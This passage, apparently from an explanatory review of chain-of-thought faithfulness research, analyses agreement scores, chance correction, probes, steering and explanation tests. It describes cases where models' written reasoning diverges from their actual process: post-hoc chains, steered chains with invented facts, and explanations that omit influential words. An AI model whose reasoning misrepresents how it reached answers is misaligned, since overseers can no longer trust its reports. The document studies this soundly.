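The FLAN-T5 figures have a more serious problem. On ARC Easy in the dataset's order, the rows for the models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters all show 28.41% correct without a chain, 25.84% with one, and 62.04% agreement. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to produce the same figures over 2,376 questions, so someone probably copied a row by mistake. On ARC Challenge, the rows for the smallest model and the 11.3-billion-parameter model are also identical.

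Copying may not be the whole explanation. With the options shuffled, the three ARC Easy rows differ slightly but all still show accuracy near chance, while the 783-million-parameter model reaches 58% with a chain. On OpenBookQA, the 11.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy without a chain falls from 74% to 26% when the options are shuffled, although FLAN-UL2 stays at about 79%. The researchers may have run the smallest model under the names of larger ones. Whatever the cause, the lack of a trend in FLAN-T5 is weak evidence, and these five models supply a third of the points used to compute the pooled R² values. The correlation within Llama 2 does not depend on them.

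### What Bentham and colleagues conclude

Bentham and colleagues think the normalised score is more accurate than the original because it shows that models performing at chance can owe their high agreement to a preference for one letter. But they advise against using the rate at which answers change, normalised or not, to measure faithfulness, partly because accuracy predicts the normalised score so well and partly because the treatment of option order affects that score so much.

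They reject the idea that a more accurate model must have less faithful chains. Capable models often write chains that people find plausible. They argue that if those chains were unfaithful whenever a model did well, the model would have to reason differently from people in all those cases, and they evidently find this too sweeping to believe. The argument isn't conclusive, since a model can reach correct answers by unfamiliar methods, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59.

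Bentham and colleagues suggest another explanation for high agreement in capable models. Such a model might hold the information in its chain within its parameters and use it even when nobody asks for the steps. To test this, they propose locating the parameters that correspond to each written step and disturbing them. If the chain is faithful, this should affect the answer more than disturbing random parameters. They did not run the test. In their slides, they leave open whether larger models are less faithful or whether current methods cannot detect their faithfulness.

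Bentham and colleagues also say that their Llama 2 results support Lanham and colleagues' claim that only models within a certain range of capability seem to produce faithful reasoning. In Llama 2, agreement rises with size both before and after the correction for letter bias. They also accept that Anthropic's smaller models may have had no letter bias. Since they agree that the score rises with size in capable models, the dispute is mainly about whether it measures faithfulness.

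## Why two accurate answers agree by arithmetic alone

Two highly accurate sets of answers to the same questions must mostly agree, because each question has only one correct answer. On ARC Easy, the assistant that Lanham and colleagues tested was right 96% of the time both with and without a chain of thought. It was wrong about 4% of the time in each condition, so at most about 8% of the questions had a wrong answer in at least one condition. On the rest, both answers were correct and therefore the same. The answers had to agree on at least about 92% of the questions, whether or not the model used its written reasoning.

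### The range that accuracy allows

Let a be a model's accuracy without a chain and b its accuracy with one. Even if the two sets of errors never fall on the same question, together they cover a share of only (1 − a) + (1 − b). That leaves a + b − 1 where both answers are correct, so agreement cannot be lower than this. There is also an upper limit. If the chain raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, at least 10% of the answers must have changed from wrong to right. Agreement therefore lies in the range

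max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|

On AQuA, where the same assistant scored 28% without a chain and 43% with one, agreement between its two sets of answers could be anywhere from 0 to 85%. On ARC Easy, it had to be between 92% and 100%. Ranking the eight tasks by the largest share of answers that could have changed gives almost the same order as ranking them by AOC, with only TruthfulQA out of place.

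This limit does not fully explain the scores. Lanham and colleagues report that the chain changed fewer than 10% of the answers on OpenBookQA and on both ARC sets. The accuracies would have allowed changes of up to 34% on OpenBookQA and 22% on ARC Challenge. Accuracy alone kept the figure below 10% only on ARC Easy, where the maximum is 8%.

### Agreement between independent answers

The range shows what is possible, but not how much agreement to expect. For that, imagine that the two answers are independent, so that being right without a chain makes the model no more likely to be right with one. Both answers are then correct on a share ab of the questions, and both are wrong on (1 − a)(1 − b). With K options there are K − 1 wrong ones. If errors spread evenly over them, two wrong answers match once in K − 1 times, which gives

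expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(K − 1)

The table applies this to four-option questions when accuracy is the same with and without a chain.

| Accuracy both ways | Lowest possible agreement | Expected agreement if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 50% | 0% | 33% |
| 75% | 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 80% | 81% |
| 96% | 92% | 92% |

Expected agreement is lowest when the model guesses at random and rises with accuracy from there. Raising accuracy from 50% to 90% adds 48 percentage points of expected agreement, even if the two answers are independent.

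When a model must write its own answer instead of choosing an option, two wrong answers rarely match, so expected agreement is close to the product of the two accuracies, ab. Two unrelated answers that are each right 20% of the time would then agree on about 4% of questions, compared with 25% when there are four options. On the addition problems that Lanham and colleagues used, agreement rose with model size and was higher for easier sums, a pattern that higher accuracy would produce even if the answers were unrelated.

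### Correcting for chance

Researchers who study how far people agree when sorting things into categories have long had to deal with chance agreement. A common solution is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that there could be:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The result is 1 if the answers always match, 0 if they match as often as independent answers would, and negative if they match less often.

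Cohen estimated the expected agreement from how often each person used each category. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, estimated it from accuracy instead, to find out whether people and image-recognition networks make mistakes on the same pictures. They call the resulting score error consistency. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, pairs of people scored 0.33 on average, while people paired with ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 0.07. Error consistency counts any two wrong answers as a match, even if they differ.

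In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) remove that simplification with a measure for language models that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Their expected agreement is the formula above. They reject Cohen's original version for multiple-choice questions because option letters are not real categories, since shuffling the options changes what "A" stands for.

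Goel and colleagues' measure can also use the probabilities a model gives each option. If a model puts 51% on one option without a chain and 49% on it with one, its probabilities have barely changed, but comparing only its top choices counts this as a changed answer. If the probabilities are unavailable, the measure gives the chosen option a probability of 1. Goel and colleagues designed it to compare different models, but the same formula can compare one model's answers with and without a chain.

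### The correction applied to Llama 2

The table uses the accuracies and agreement scores that Bentham and colleagues published for Llama 2 on the two ARC benchmarks, with the options in the dataset's order. The expected and corrected values are this report's own calculations, based on the assumption that each question has four options, which is true of nearly all ARC questions.

| Benchmark and model | Correct without CoT | Correct with CoT | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Corrected agreement |
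|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy, 7B | 75.4% | 72.8% | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.44 |
| ARC Easy, 13B | 83.5% | 83.1% | 82.9% | 70.3% | 0.42 |
| ARC Easy, 70B | 92.4% | 91.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 0.46 |
| ARC Challenge, 7B | 57.6% | 58.4% | 66.6% | 39.5% | 0.45 |
| ARC Challenge, 13B | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.9% | 46.5% | 0.46 |
| ARC Challenge, 70B | 76.7% | 76.6% | 76.4% | 60.6% | 0.40 |

Observed agreement rises by 16 points on ARC Easy and by 10 on ARC Challenge. On the original interpretation, this would mean that the larger models' reasoning is less faithful. But expected agreement rises more, by 28 and 21 points, and corrected agreement shows no trend. The standard errors are roughly 0.02 to 0.05, so the differences between sizes could easily be due to chance.

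The same calculation gives no common trend on five other benchmarks. Between the smallest and the largest model, corrected agreement goes from 0.34 to 0.40 on HellaSwag, from 0.35 to 0.41 on LogiQA and from 0.37 to 0.38 on OpenBookQA. It falls from 0.38 to 0.27 on MMLU and from 0.32 to 0.23 on AQuA, where questions have five options. Only the fall on MMLU is clearly larger than sampling error, and there the largest model answered just 500 questions. (TruthfulQA is left out because its questions vary in their number of options.)

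But the flat result on ARC depends on keeping the options in the same order. When Bentham and colleagues used different orders with and without a chain, corrected agreement increased with model size, from 0.26 to 0.28 to 0.34 on ARC Easy and from 0.24 to 0.30 to 0.36 on ARC Challenge. Letter bias may be one reason. It adds matches when the order stays the same, probably more in the smaller models, which could hide a rise in how often the models choose the same content twice.

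### What the correction does not remove

Even the rise in the runs with different orders need not mean that larger models rely less on their chains. The formula treats all questions as equally hard for the model, but real questions vary in difficulty, and that variation alone creates agreement. For example, a model might know the answers to two thirds of the questions and guess at random among four options on the rest, with or without a chain. It would be right 75% of the time, and its two answers would match on 75% of the questions. The expected agreement under the formula is 58%, so corrected agreement would be 0.40.

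This imaginary model's score goes up when it knows more of the answers, even though the chain still has no effect. Corrected agreement is 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.40 at 75% and 0.46 at 90%. In the runs with different orders, Llama 2's accuracy on ARC Challenge rises from about 55% to 77% between the smallest and largest model. The same improvement would raise the imaginary model's score by about 0.12, which is about as much as Llama 2's score rose.

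Geirhos and colleagues warn that kappa still depends on accuracy, even though it corrects for it. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction. Question difficulty accounted for little of this trend, so capable models must also agree for other reasons. Two separate models can therefore agree well beyond chance, and so can two answers that one model reached by different routes.

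Errors also cluster on particular options, because a good exam question has a tempting wrong answer and TruthfulQA consists of questions based on common misconceptions. In the extreme case, where two wrong answers to a question are always the same, Llama 2's corrected agreement on ARC Challenge would be 0.32, 0.36 and 0.34 instead of 0.45, 0.46 and 0.40. The smallest model's score falls the most because that model makes the most errors. Assuming that errors spread evenly can therefore change how models compare, as well as their scores.

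Correcting for accuracy also doesn't remove the effect of letter bias. The smallest Pythia model had 23% accuracy on the 500 ARC Easy questions it answered in the dataset's order, and it gave the same answer with and without a chain on all of them. Its corrected agreement is therefore 1. Cohen's original kappa would handle this case better, because its expected agreement for a model that always chooses A is 1. But kappa doesn't account for accuracy, so it would not correct for the agreement that results from accuracy alone.

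Random sampling, by contrast, lowers agreement. Both Lanham and colleagues and Bentham and colleagues sampled the chains at a temperature of 0.8, a setting that lets chance affect the choice of each word, so two chains for the same question can lead to different answers. Suppose that two chains lead to the same answer 85% of the time, and that the answers with and without a chain agree on 80% of the questions. Replacing the chain with a second one would change 15% of the answers, so chance may explain most of the 20% that change when the chain is removed. A model that is sure of an answer will reach it through almost any chain, so this noise probably lowers agreement most in weaker models and on harder questions, where it looks like greater reliance on the chain.

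The corrected score also becomes unstable when accuracy is close to perfect, because few answers can change. On ARC Easy, Llama 2 70B changed 89 of its 1,098 answers, while independent answers would have differed on about 165. Ten more matches would have raised its corrected agreement from 0.46 to 0.52. Geirhos and colleagues saw the same instability in simulations, and they recommend comparing systems on tasks where accuracy is neither perfect nor at chance.

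A more basic problem is that the correction can hide the reliance on the chain that it should help to measure. If a model is always right with a chain, its two answers agree if and only if the answer without a chain is also right, so agreement equals a. Expected agreement is also a, because b is 1, so corrected agreement is 0 whether the model needs its chain for a tenth of the questions or half of them. Accuracy without a chain depends partly on how much the model needs the chain, and a formula that takes this accuracy as given discards that information. Comparing models on questions of matched difficulty (discussed later) avoids some of these problems but not all.

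Even a perfectly corrected score would measure reliance rather than faithfulness, because matching answers do not show how they were produced. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort always give the same output although they work differently.

### Shortened chains and inserted mistakes

The limits on agreement also apply to early answering, with the accuracy of the answer at each cut replacing a. If accuracy on ARC Easy stays at 96% however much of the chain the model sees, at least 92% of the answers must match the final one at every cut, so the AOC cannot exceed 0.08. Lanham and colleagues measured 0.02 for ARC Easy and 0.44 for AQuA, which ARC Easy could not have reached at 96% accuracy.

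The formula for expected agreement applies only at the first cut, where the chain is empty and the test is the same as the agreement score. At later cuts, the two answers follow some of the same chain text, so independence is no longer a sensible baseline. When only the last sentence is missing, they share nearly all of that text, and with the whole chain they match by construction. A corrected AOC would therefore need a different baseline at each cut.

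Accuracy is harder to correct for when the test inserts mistakes. The limits still hold if a stands for accuracy after the mistake, but the mistake itself affects that accuracy. A model that follows inserted mistakes will often answer wrongly, so correcting for its lower accuracy would cancel much of the effect the test is meant to detect. The wrong answers also will not be spread evenly across the options, because a particular mistake leads towards a particular option. In the television question, the altered figure led the model to 4.67%.

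A better baseline for this test would be to keep the original sentence, let the model write a new continuation from there, and count how often the answer changes when no mistake has been added. This would also account for changes from random sampling.

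## When a capable model does not need its written steps

Agreement also rises because, as Lanham and colleagues predicted, a more capable model can reach more answers without its chain of thought. In these cases, greater ability does reduce the model's reliance on its written steps, whereas two correct answers match regardless of reliance. The higher agreement does not show how the model uses those steps when it could have answered without them.

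### Answers without written reasoning

In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao guessed that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. His test question was the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. To answer it, a model has to recall 92 and 76 and add them to get 168, without writing down either number. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly 128 times out of 128. The older Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also always succeeded if the prompt contained ten examples or repeated the question five times. Gao's question had been public for years, so the models may have seen it in training, but an edit test would show no reliance on the chain whether they remembered the answer or worked it out.

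Capable models still miss many harder questions when they can't write out their steps. In another post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt made Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately, and it solved 45% of them. When he put meaningless filler before the answer, such as a row of counting numbers, it solved 51%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from rows of dots, and Greenblatt notes that models released before 2024 generally showed no benefit from filler.

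Newer models can answer some questions that once required written steps, just as larger models in the first experiments needed no steps for short sums. Some can also use extra text to do computation that the text does not express. This complicates the edit tests, because removing a chain of thought also removes the extra text available for that computation, so the answer may change even if the model did not use the chain's content.

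### Three processes behind one score

Suppose a model writes that uranium has atomic number 92, that Euler died at 76, and that their sum is 168. Suppose it still answers 168 when researchers remove these steps. At least three processes could have produced the original answer.

One possibility is that the model's answer of 168 was already fixed by the time it finished reading the question, and it then wrote a chain of thought that led there.

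Another possibility is re-derivation, in which the model did add the two numbers it had written, but when the chain is missing, it recalls both numbers again and adds them internally.

The model may also compute the answer in two ways at once, with some parts of the network adding the written numbers while others work out the sum directly from the question. Dutta and colleagues (2024), cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found evidence that models solved problems through shortcuts while also following the written procedure, and that the two pathways converged in later layers.

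With re-derivation, the chain is faithful because the model took the steps it described. With parallel computation, the chain correctly describes part of the process and omits the rest, so whether to call it unfaithful depends on how much the omitted part contributed. Early commitment is the most suspect case because the chain did not help produce the answer, but even then its description may be accurate. The description is correct if the model recalled 92 and 76 internally before it began to write, but false if the model had memorised 168 as the answer to a well-known question.

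An edit test cannot distinguish these cases because the run without the chain only shows what the model can do without it. The three processes differ in what happens when the chain is present, and the test records only the final answer from that run. Philosophers of causation discuss a similar problem, in which one person breaks a window with a stone while another stands ready to throw. The first stone caused the break even though the window would have broken without it.

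Inserting an error into the written steps also doesn't establish whether a model uses them, because a model that does may still reject the error, and a model that chose its answer before writing the steps may follow it.

### Answers that are readable before the chain

Researchers can look for early commitment inside the model. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did so in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five open models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered yes-or-no questions from four tasks: spotting anachronisms, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and deciding whether a statement follows from given premises.

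For each model and task, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity on 500 questions, at the last token before the chain of thought began. They averaged this activity separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. They tested the probe on 500 new questions and measured its success by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing. They shuffled which letter stood for "yes", so a preference for one letter could not explain the probe's success.

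They also ran two edit tests on 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. In one, they replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis. In the other, they replaced it with a version that GPT-5 had altered slightly to imply the opposite answer. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Task | Correct without CoT | Correct with CoT | AUROC of probe | Answers changed by removal | Answers changed by misleading chain |
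|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 86% | 86% | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 72% | 82% | 0.91 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.75 | 6% | 32% |

Removing the chain changed about as few answers on logical deduction as on anachronisms, so an agreement score would be similar for the two tasks. But before the chain began, the probe could predict the eventual answer almost perfectly for anachronisms and much less well for logical deduction. The models seem to have worked out many of the deduction answers after that point, which fits re-derivation better than early commitment. This evidence is not conclusive, because the probe detects one simple pattern at one token and could miss an answer stored in another form. A preference for one letter could also have kept some answers the same after the chain was removed.

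The deduction results show that rare answer changes after removal do not establish that the models form their answers before the chain, although Cox and colleagues treat them as direct support for that idea. The opposite mismatch occurred on the sports questions, where the probe for Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.956, yet removing the chain changed 52% of the answers. The same model was right 78% of the time under a prompt designed for answers without reasoning, so many of these changes probably came from the odd format, in which an ellipsis followed examples with full chains.

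Misleading chains changed the most answers on anachronisms, where the probe was nearly perfect and removal had little effect. Removal alone would imply that the models don't need their chains on this task, while misleading chains alone would imply that they depend on them heavily. Cox and colleagues suggest that the models form an answer early but give it up when the text contradicts it. A model that follows an inserted error may therefore have had an answer before it started writing.

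Accuracy could also distort the probe results. If a model's final answer is usually right, a probe that merely detected the correct answer would usually predict the model's answer, whether or not the model used that information. For a model that is right 90% of the time, such a probe would score about 0.9. This could explain the 0.878 that Gemma 2 9B reached on logical deduction, where it was right 89.6% of the time with a chain. It can't explain the results on anachronisms, where Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right only 67% of the time but the probe scored 0.988. The probe must have predicted many of the model's mistakes.

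### Pushing the model towards the other answer

To test whether the pattern affects the answer, Cox and colleagues used steering. At every token after the prompt, they added a multiple of the probe's direction to the model's internal activity to push the model away from its original answer. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to the probe's. For every model and task, pushing along the probe's direction changed more answers, and the gap was widest in the two largest models. Strong enough random pushes changed about half the answers, as guessing between two options would.

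In some steered chains, the model invented facts to support the new answer. On one sports question, a model that had answered correctly before steering wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. In other chains, the model stated the right premises and then contradicted them. In one, it restated that limes are the cheapest fruit on the stall and then rejected that statement. Cox and colleagues argue that in the second kind of chain, the model did not get its answer from the text, because nothing in the text supports it.

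That argument is limited because they also steered at the tokens where the model gives its answer. As they acknowledge, this may have changed the answer directly without altering an earlier decision. In a random sample of 200 steered chains, the classifying model labelled 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, which looks more like damaged reasoning than a skilful defence of a chosen answer. Steering shows that chains can be made to fit an answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

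The results were also weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason before answering. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had barely more effect than random pushes. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models decide on their answers largely while writing the chain of thought.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Larger reasoning models show signs of early commitment on easy questions. Boppana and colleagues compared their probes with a second language model that read the chain so far and reported whether the chain had reached an answer. On the MMLU exam questions, the probes could predict the answer long before the second model could. In 215 of 522 chains from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the eventual answer at least 90% probability throughout. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the probe and the second model improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1,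 but their rates still differed noticeably for GPT-OSS 120B.

One of the MMLU questions asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe immediately gave option B over 90% confidence, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. If the probe is accurate, this chain makes the answer look less settled than it was, even if all its statements about the options are true.

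However, an early answer is not always final. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached about 90% confidence in an answer that would be correct for Python 2. At step 38, the chain of thought reached the difference between the versions, and the answer changed in both the text and the probe's prediction. A researcher who took that 90% confidence as proof of commitment would have dismissed the steps that corrected the mistake.

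*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* compared easy and hard questions by inserting an error into chains of thought that had led Gemma 2 9B to the right answer, then letting the model continue. The model then gave a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), 22.3% on MMLU, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Its accuracy without inserted errors fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%. Human annotators found that the scoring overstated the rate of wrong answers on BIG-Bench Hard, but in their sample that rate was still higher than on MMLU.

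The inserted errors on GSM8K were of a different kind, so the comparison within MMLU is cleaner. All the MMLU subjects had the same types of error and four answer options, and the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Llama 3.1 8B, which was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets, gave wrong answers more often on each. This fits the view that models depend more on their written steps when a question is hard for them, at least among models of this size.

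Cases where a model recovers from an error are harder to interpret. The study distinguishes silent recovery from open correction, such as writing that the problem says 3 and not 7. A language model labeled between 4% and 89% of the recoveries silent, depending on its instructions. Even with a reliable label, a silent recovery could mean that the tested model ignored its text or that it went back to the question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* argues that the model can't derive the answer again from the question if it has to continue its chain instead of answering in a new turn. But the question is still in the prompt, and a model that corrects 7 to 3 has evidently consulted it. The study does accept that a model can ignore inserted errors and still reason faithfully.

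### More samples from the same model

Comparisons between tasks or models change several things at once. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tried to change accuracy while keeping the model the same by using self-consistency, which samples several chains and takes the most common answer. Four models answered 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 chains per problem. Mehta defined "faithfulness" as the share of chains whose answer differed from the one the model gave when told to write only a number.

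| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 chains | Share of answers that differed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect of extra sampling depends on the model. He suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several chains, second-guessing answers that were right. The design can't support this, because the model writes every chain from the same prompt without seeing the others, and the vote takes place afterwards. The average share of differing answers should therefore be the same for 1, 5 or 20 chains, apart from chance. It barely changed for GPT-5.2 and Gemini but rose from 0.27 to 0.89 for Claude, so something other than the number of chains must explain Claude's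 increase.

Data-processing errors are a likely cause. An accuracy of 74.3% is impossible with 100 problems, and the unrounded score of 0.891 is impossible with 500 chains, so some results must be missing. If the software counted missing answers as changed answers, the score would rise. Claude's 78% accuracy is also suspiciously low, since the much smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 86.5% on a larger sample of the same benchmark. Mehta's confidence intervals are also too narrow. For the score of 0.27 from 100 single chains, he gives 0.23 to 0.31, but the usual calculation gives about 0.18 to 0.36.

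Even without these errors, we would learn little from the experiment about how ability affects reliance, because voting makes the combined answer more accurate without making the model better at answering without written steps. The single-chain result for DeepSeek is more informative. DeepSeek was right 98% of the time with a chain, and 44% of its direct answers differed from its answers after a chain, so its accuracy without a chain must have been between 54% and 58%. The 44% that Mehta calls faithfulness is therefore within two percentage points of DeepSeek's error rate without written steps.

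### Whether unneeded reasoning deserves less trust

Lanham and colleagues hold, with good reason, that reasoning deserves less trust when it does not change the answer. If a model cannot reach an answer without writing steps, the text must contribute something to the computation, which limits how far it can depart from the real process. That limit disappears when the model can do without the text. The chain about "New World Order" and the invented claim about Messi show what the text can then look like.

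But losing a reason to trust a chain is not evidence that the chain is false. The argument also applies only if the model reasoned after the fact, and an unchanged answer does not establish that, as we saw with the deduction questions. Low reliance is also not always a fault. Cox and colleagues suggest that a capable model given a flawed chain for a simple question should perhaps ignore it and answer correctly, although an edit test would count that as unfaithful.

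Bentham and colleagues reply that higher accuracy does not by itself make reasoning less faithful. This is logically correct, because a model that can answer without its steps may still describe its process accurately. They also suggest that the knowledge in larger models' chains of thought is stored in their weights, but this is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

If they are right, the intermediate facts should appear in the model's internal activity even when it writes nothing. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found one such case, in which features for "Texas" linked Dallas to Austin. Opus 4.5's correct answer to Gao's question, 168, is compatible with the idea but does not show that the model retrieved 92 and 76. Other evidence is less favourable. Haiku added 36 and 59 by a method quite unlike the one it described, so a model's weights can contain a method for reaching the answer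 that differs from the one it writes down. When Cox and colleagues translated their probe directions into words, they found general judgements, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. The models seem to have had a verdict before the chain began, but the probes do not show whether they reached it through the steps they later wrote.

Bentham and colleagues are therefore right that the score does not establish unfaithfulness, but their explanation for high agreement would make the chains faithful only if the hidden steps match the written ones. Cox and colleagues propose to help clarify what the early verdict does by steering the model while it writes its chain and ending the steering before it states the answer. A changed answer could then no longer come from steering the final words directly.

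## Why other faithfulness tests rise with size or show no trend

Among capable models, the edit tests show less reliance on written reasoning as size increases. In other tests of explanations, larger models were more faithful, or size made no clear difference. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which it calls causal faithfulness, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation reflects how the model decided. The results need not conflict, because a larger model could need its written steps less and still describe its decisions better. However, greater ability can also raise scores on the other tests without making the descriptions any truer, and it does so differently in each test.

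### Inserting a word into the question

Siegel and colleagues change the question instead of the explanation. They insert a random adjective or adverb, run the model again, and record whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation mentions the word. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B read about a teacher telling her students to be quiet, and judged whether the text implied or contradicted the statement that she wants her class to enjoy a field trip. It answered that the text did neither. When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the model switched to "contradiction", and its explanation mentioned the exultant enjoyment. In another example, the model was nearly certain that a text left open whether a man was outdoors. After the researchers inserted "greyish" before "building", it was 94% confident that he was outdoors. The explanation did not mention "greyish", so the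 researchers call it unfaithful.

Many such insertions can be sorted by influence and mention. The numbers here are invented.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Answer unchanged | 190 | 760 | 950 |

An earlier measure, the Counterfactual Test of Atanasova and colleagues, uses only the top row. The explanations mention 30 of the 50 words that mattered, so the score is 60%. But a model could score 100% by repeating the whole question in every explanation, which would tell the reader nothing about which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore use the whole table. Their phi-CCT (CCT stands for Correlational Counterfactual Test) is the correlation between influence and mention. If the top row contains a and b and the row below it c and d, then

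phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) ≈ 0.21

The expected score is zero if a model's mentions of words are unrelated to the words' influence. The original CCT measured influence by how much the model's probabilities changed, rather than as a yes or no. The phi-CCT accounts for 92% of the variance in original CCT scores and can be computed from the model's text alone.

The correlation also depends on how often the insertions change the answer. If half of the insertions in the invented example had changed it, with the same mention rates of 60% and 20%, the phi-CCT would be 0.41 instead of 0.21. Insertions in real tests seldom change the answer. Only 1.4% did so for Qwen2.5-72B on ComVE, where a model decides which of two sentences violates common sense. If inserted adjectives change the answers of larger models less often, the phi-CCT will tend to understate those models' faithfulness.

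The researchers devised F-AUROC to remove this dependence. They ask the model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each length, they plot the share of influential words that the explanations mention against the share of uninfluential words. F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points. A score of 0.5 means that the explanations carry no information about influence, and 1 means that they separate the two kinds of word perfectly. The invented model scores 0.70 from its single point. If it mentions 80% of the influential words and 50% of the others when asked for more detail, this second point raises its score to 0.72.

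Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, most of them open models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. Of these, 41 had been trained to follow requests (instruction tuning), and 34 had only the initial training on text. They made 20,000 insertions in each of three datasets and had the models explain themselves either before or after answering. Every metric rose with task accuracy and, within families, with model size. F-AUROC was the metric most strongly associated with accuracy.

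### Ability and plausible explanations

Some of this association could come from models' ability to produce the requested format. Siegel and colleagues count a malformed response as wrong, and some of the smallest models fell below chance accuracy for this reason. A model that cannot format an answer is also unlikely to write a useful explanation, so both scores may be low at the bottom of the range for reasons that have little to do with self-description.

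Explanation length also affects the scores. A longer explanation mentions more words of every kind, which raises the score on the original Counterfactual Test. It can lower the score on the phi-CCT, where mentions of uninfluential words carry a large penalty when influential words are rare. F-AUROC handles length better, but it is designed to reward a model that can vary its level of detail on request. A model whose explanations stay the same length regardless of instructions contributes only one point to the curve, even if they are just as accurate at that length. This reward can't explain the whole trend, since the phi-CCT also rises with accuracy and has no such reward.

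A more serious problem is that an explanation can score well because it explains the task, even if it doesn't explain how the model chose its answer. A capable model will often change its answer because the new word changes the meaning, as "exultantly" arguably does. Anyone explaining the new answer would probably mention that word. A weaker model may change its answer because of a word that is irrelevant to the question, and a sensible-sounding explanation will leave that word out. The capable model would therefore score higher even if neither model had any insight into its own decisions.

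Siegel and colleagues recognise this limit. They write that an accurate model probably faces no conflict between plausibility and faithfulness on common-sense tasks, and they warn against assuming that the trend extends to decisions a model has reason to hide. Their result is good evidence that the explanations of larger models match their behaviour better on ordinary questions, but weaker evidence that larger models have more self-knowledge.

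### Rewriting a text to reverse the answer

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), the model edits the text itself. It first classifies a text, for instance a film review as positive or negative. It then rewrites the review with as few changes as possible, aiming to flip its own label, and classifies the new version without being told where it came from. The researchers call the rewrite a faithful explanation if the label changes. Their second task, from the e-SNLI dataset, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

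They tested ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families under three prompts. The table shows the flip rates averaged over the prompts.

| Model | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 4% | 20% |
| Llama 3B | 46% | 23% |
| Llama 8B | 90% | 63% |
| Llama 70B | 89% | 88% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen 3B | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen 14B | 80% | 87% |
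| Qwen 32B | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen 72B | 87% | 94% |

When model size doubles, the flip rate rises by about 12 percentage points on average, and the odds of a flip roughly double. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.68 to 2.40. It is probably too narrow, because the 60 results behind it come from only ten models and two datasets, and Kalyvas and colleagues call these statistics descriptive. Most of the rise occurs below about 8 billion parameters. On film reviews, Llama's flip rate does not rise between 8 and 70 billion, and Qwen's does not rise on either task between 32 and 72 billion.

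The lowest scores are hard to interpret as unfaithfulness. Llama 1B flipped its label on 4% of film reviews, although a model that labelled both versions at random would flip on half of them. Under the basic prompt, its rewritten reviews differed substantially from the originals, so it wasn't simply copying them. It most likely gave nearly every review the same label, much as the smallest Pythia models kept choosing the same letter. If so, almost no edit could change the label, however well the model could predict its own labels.

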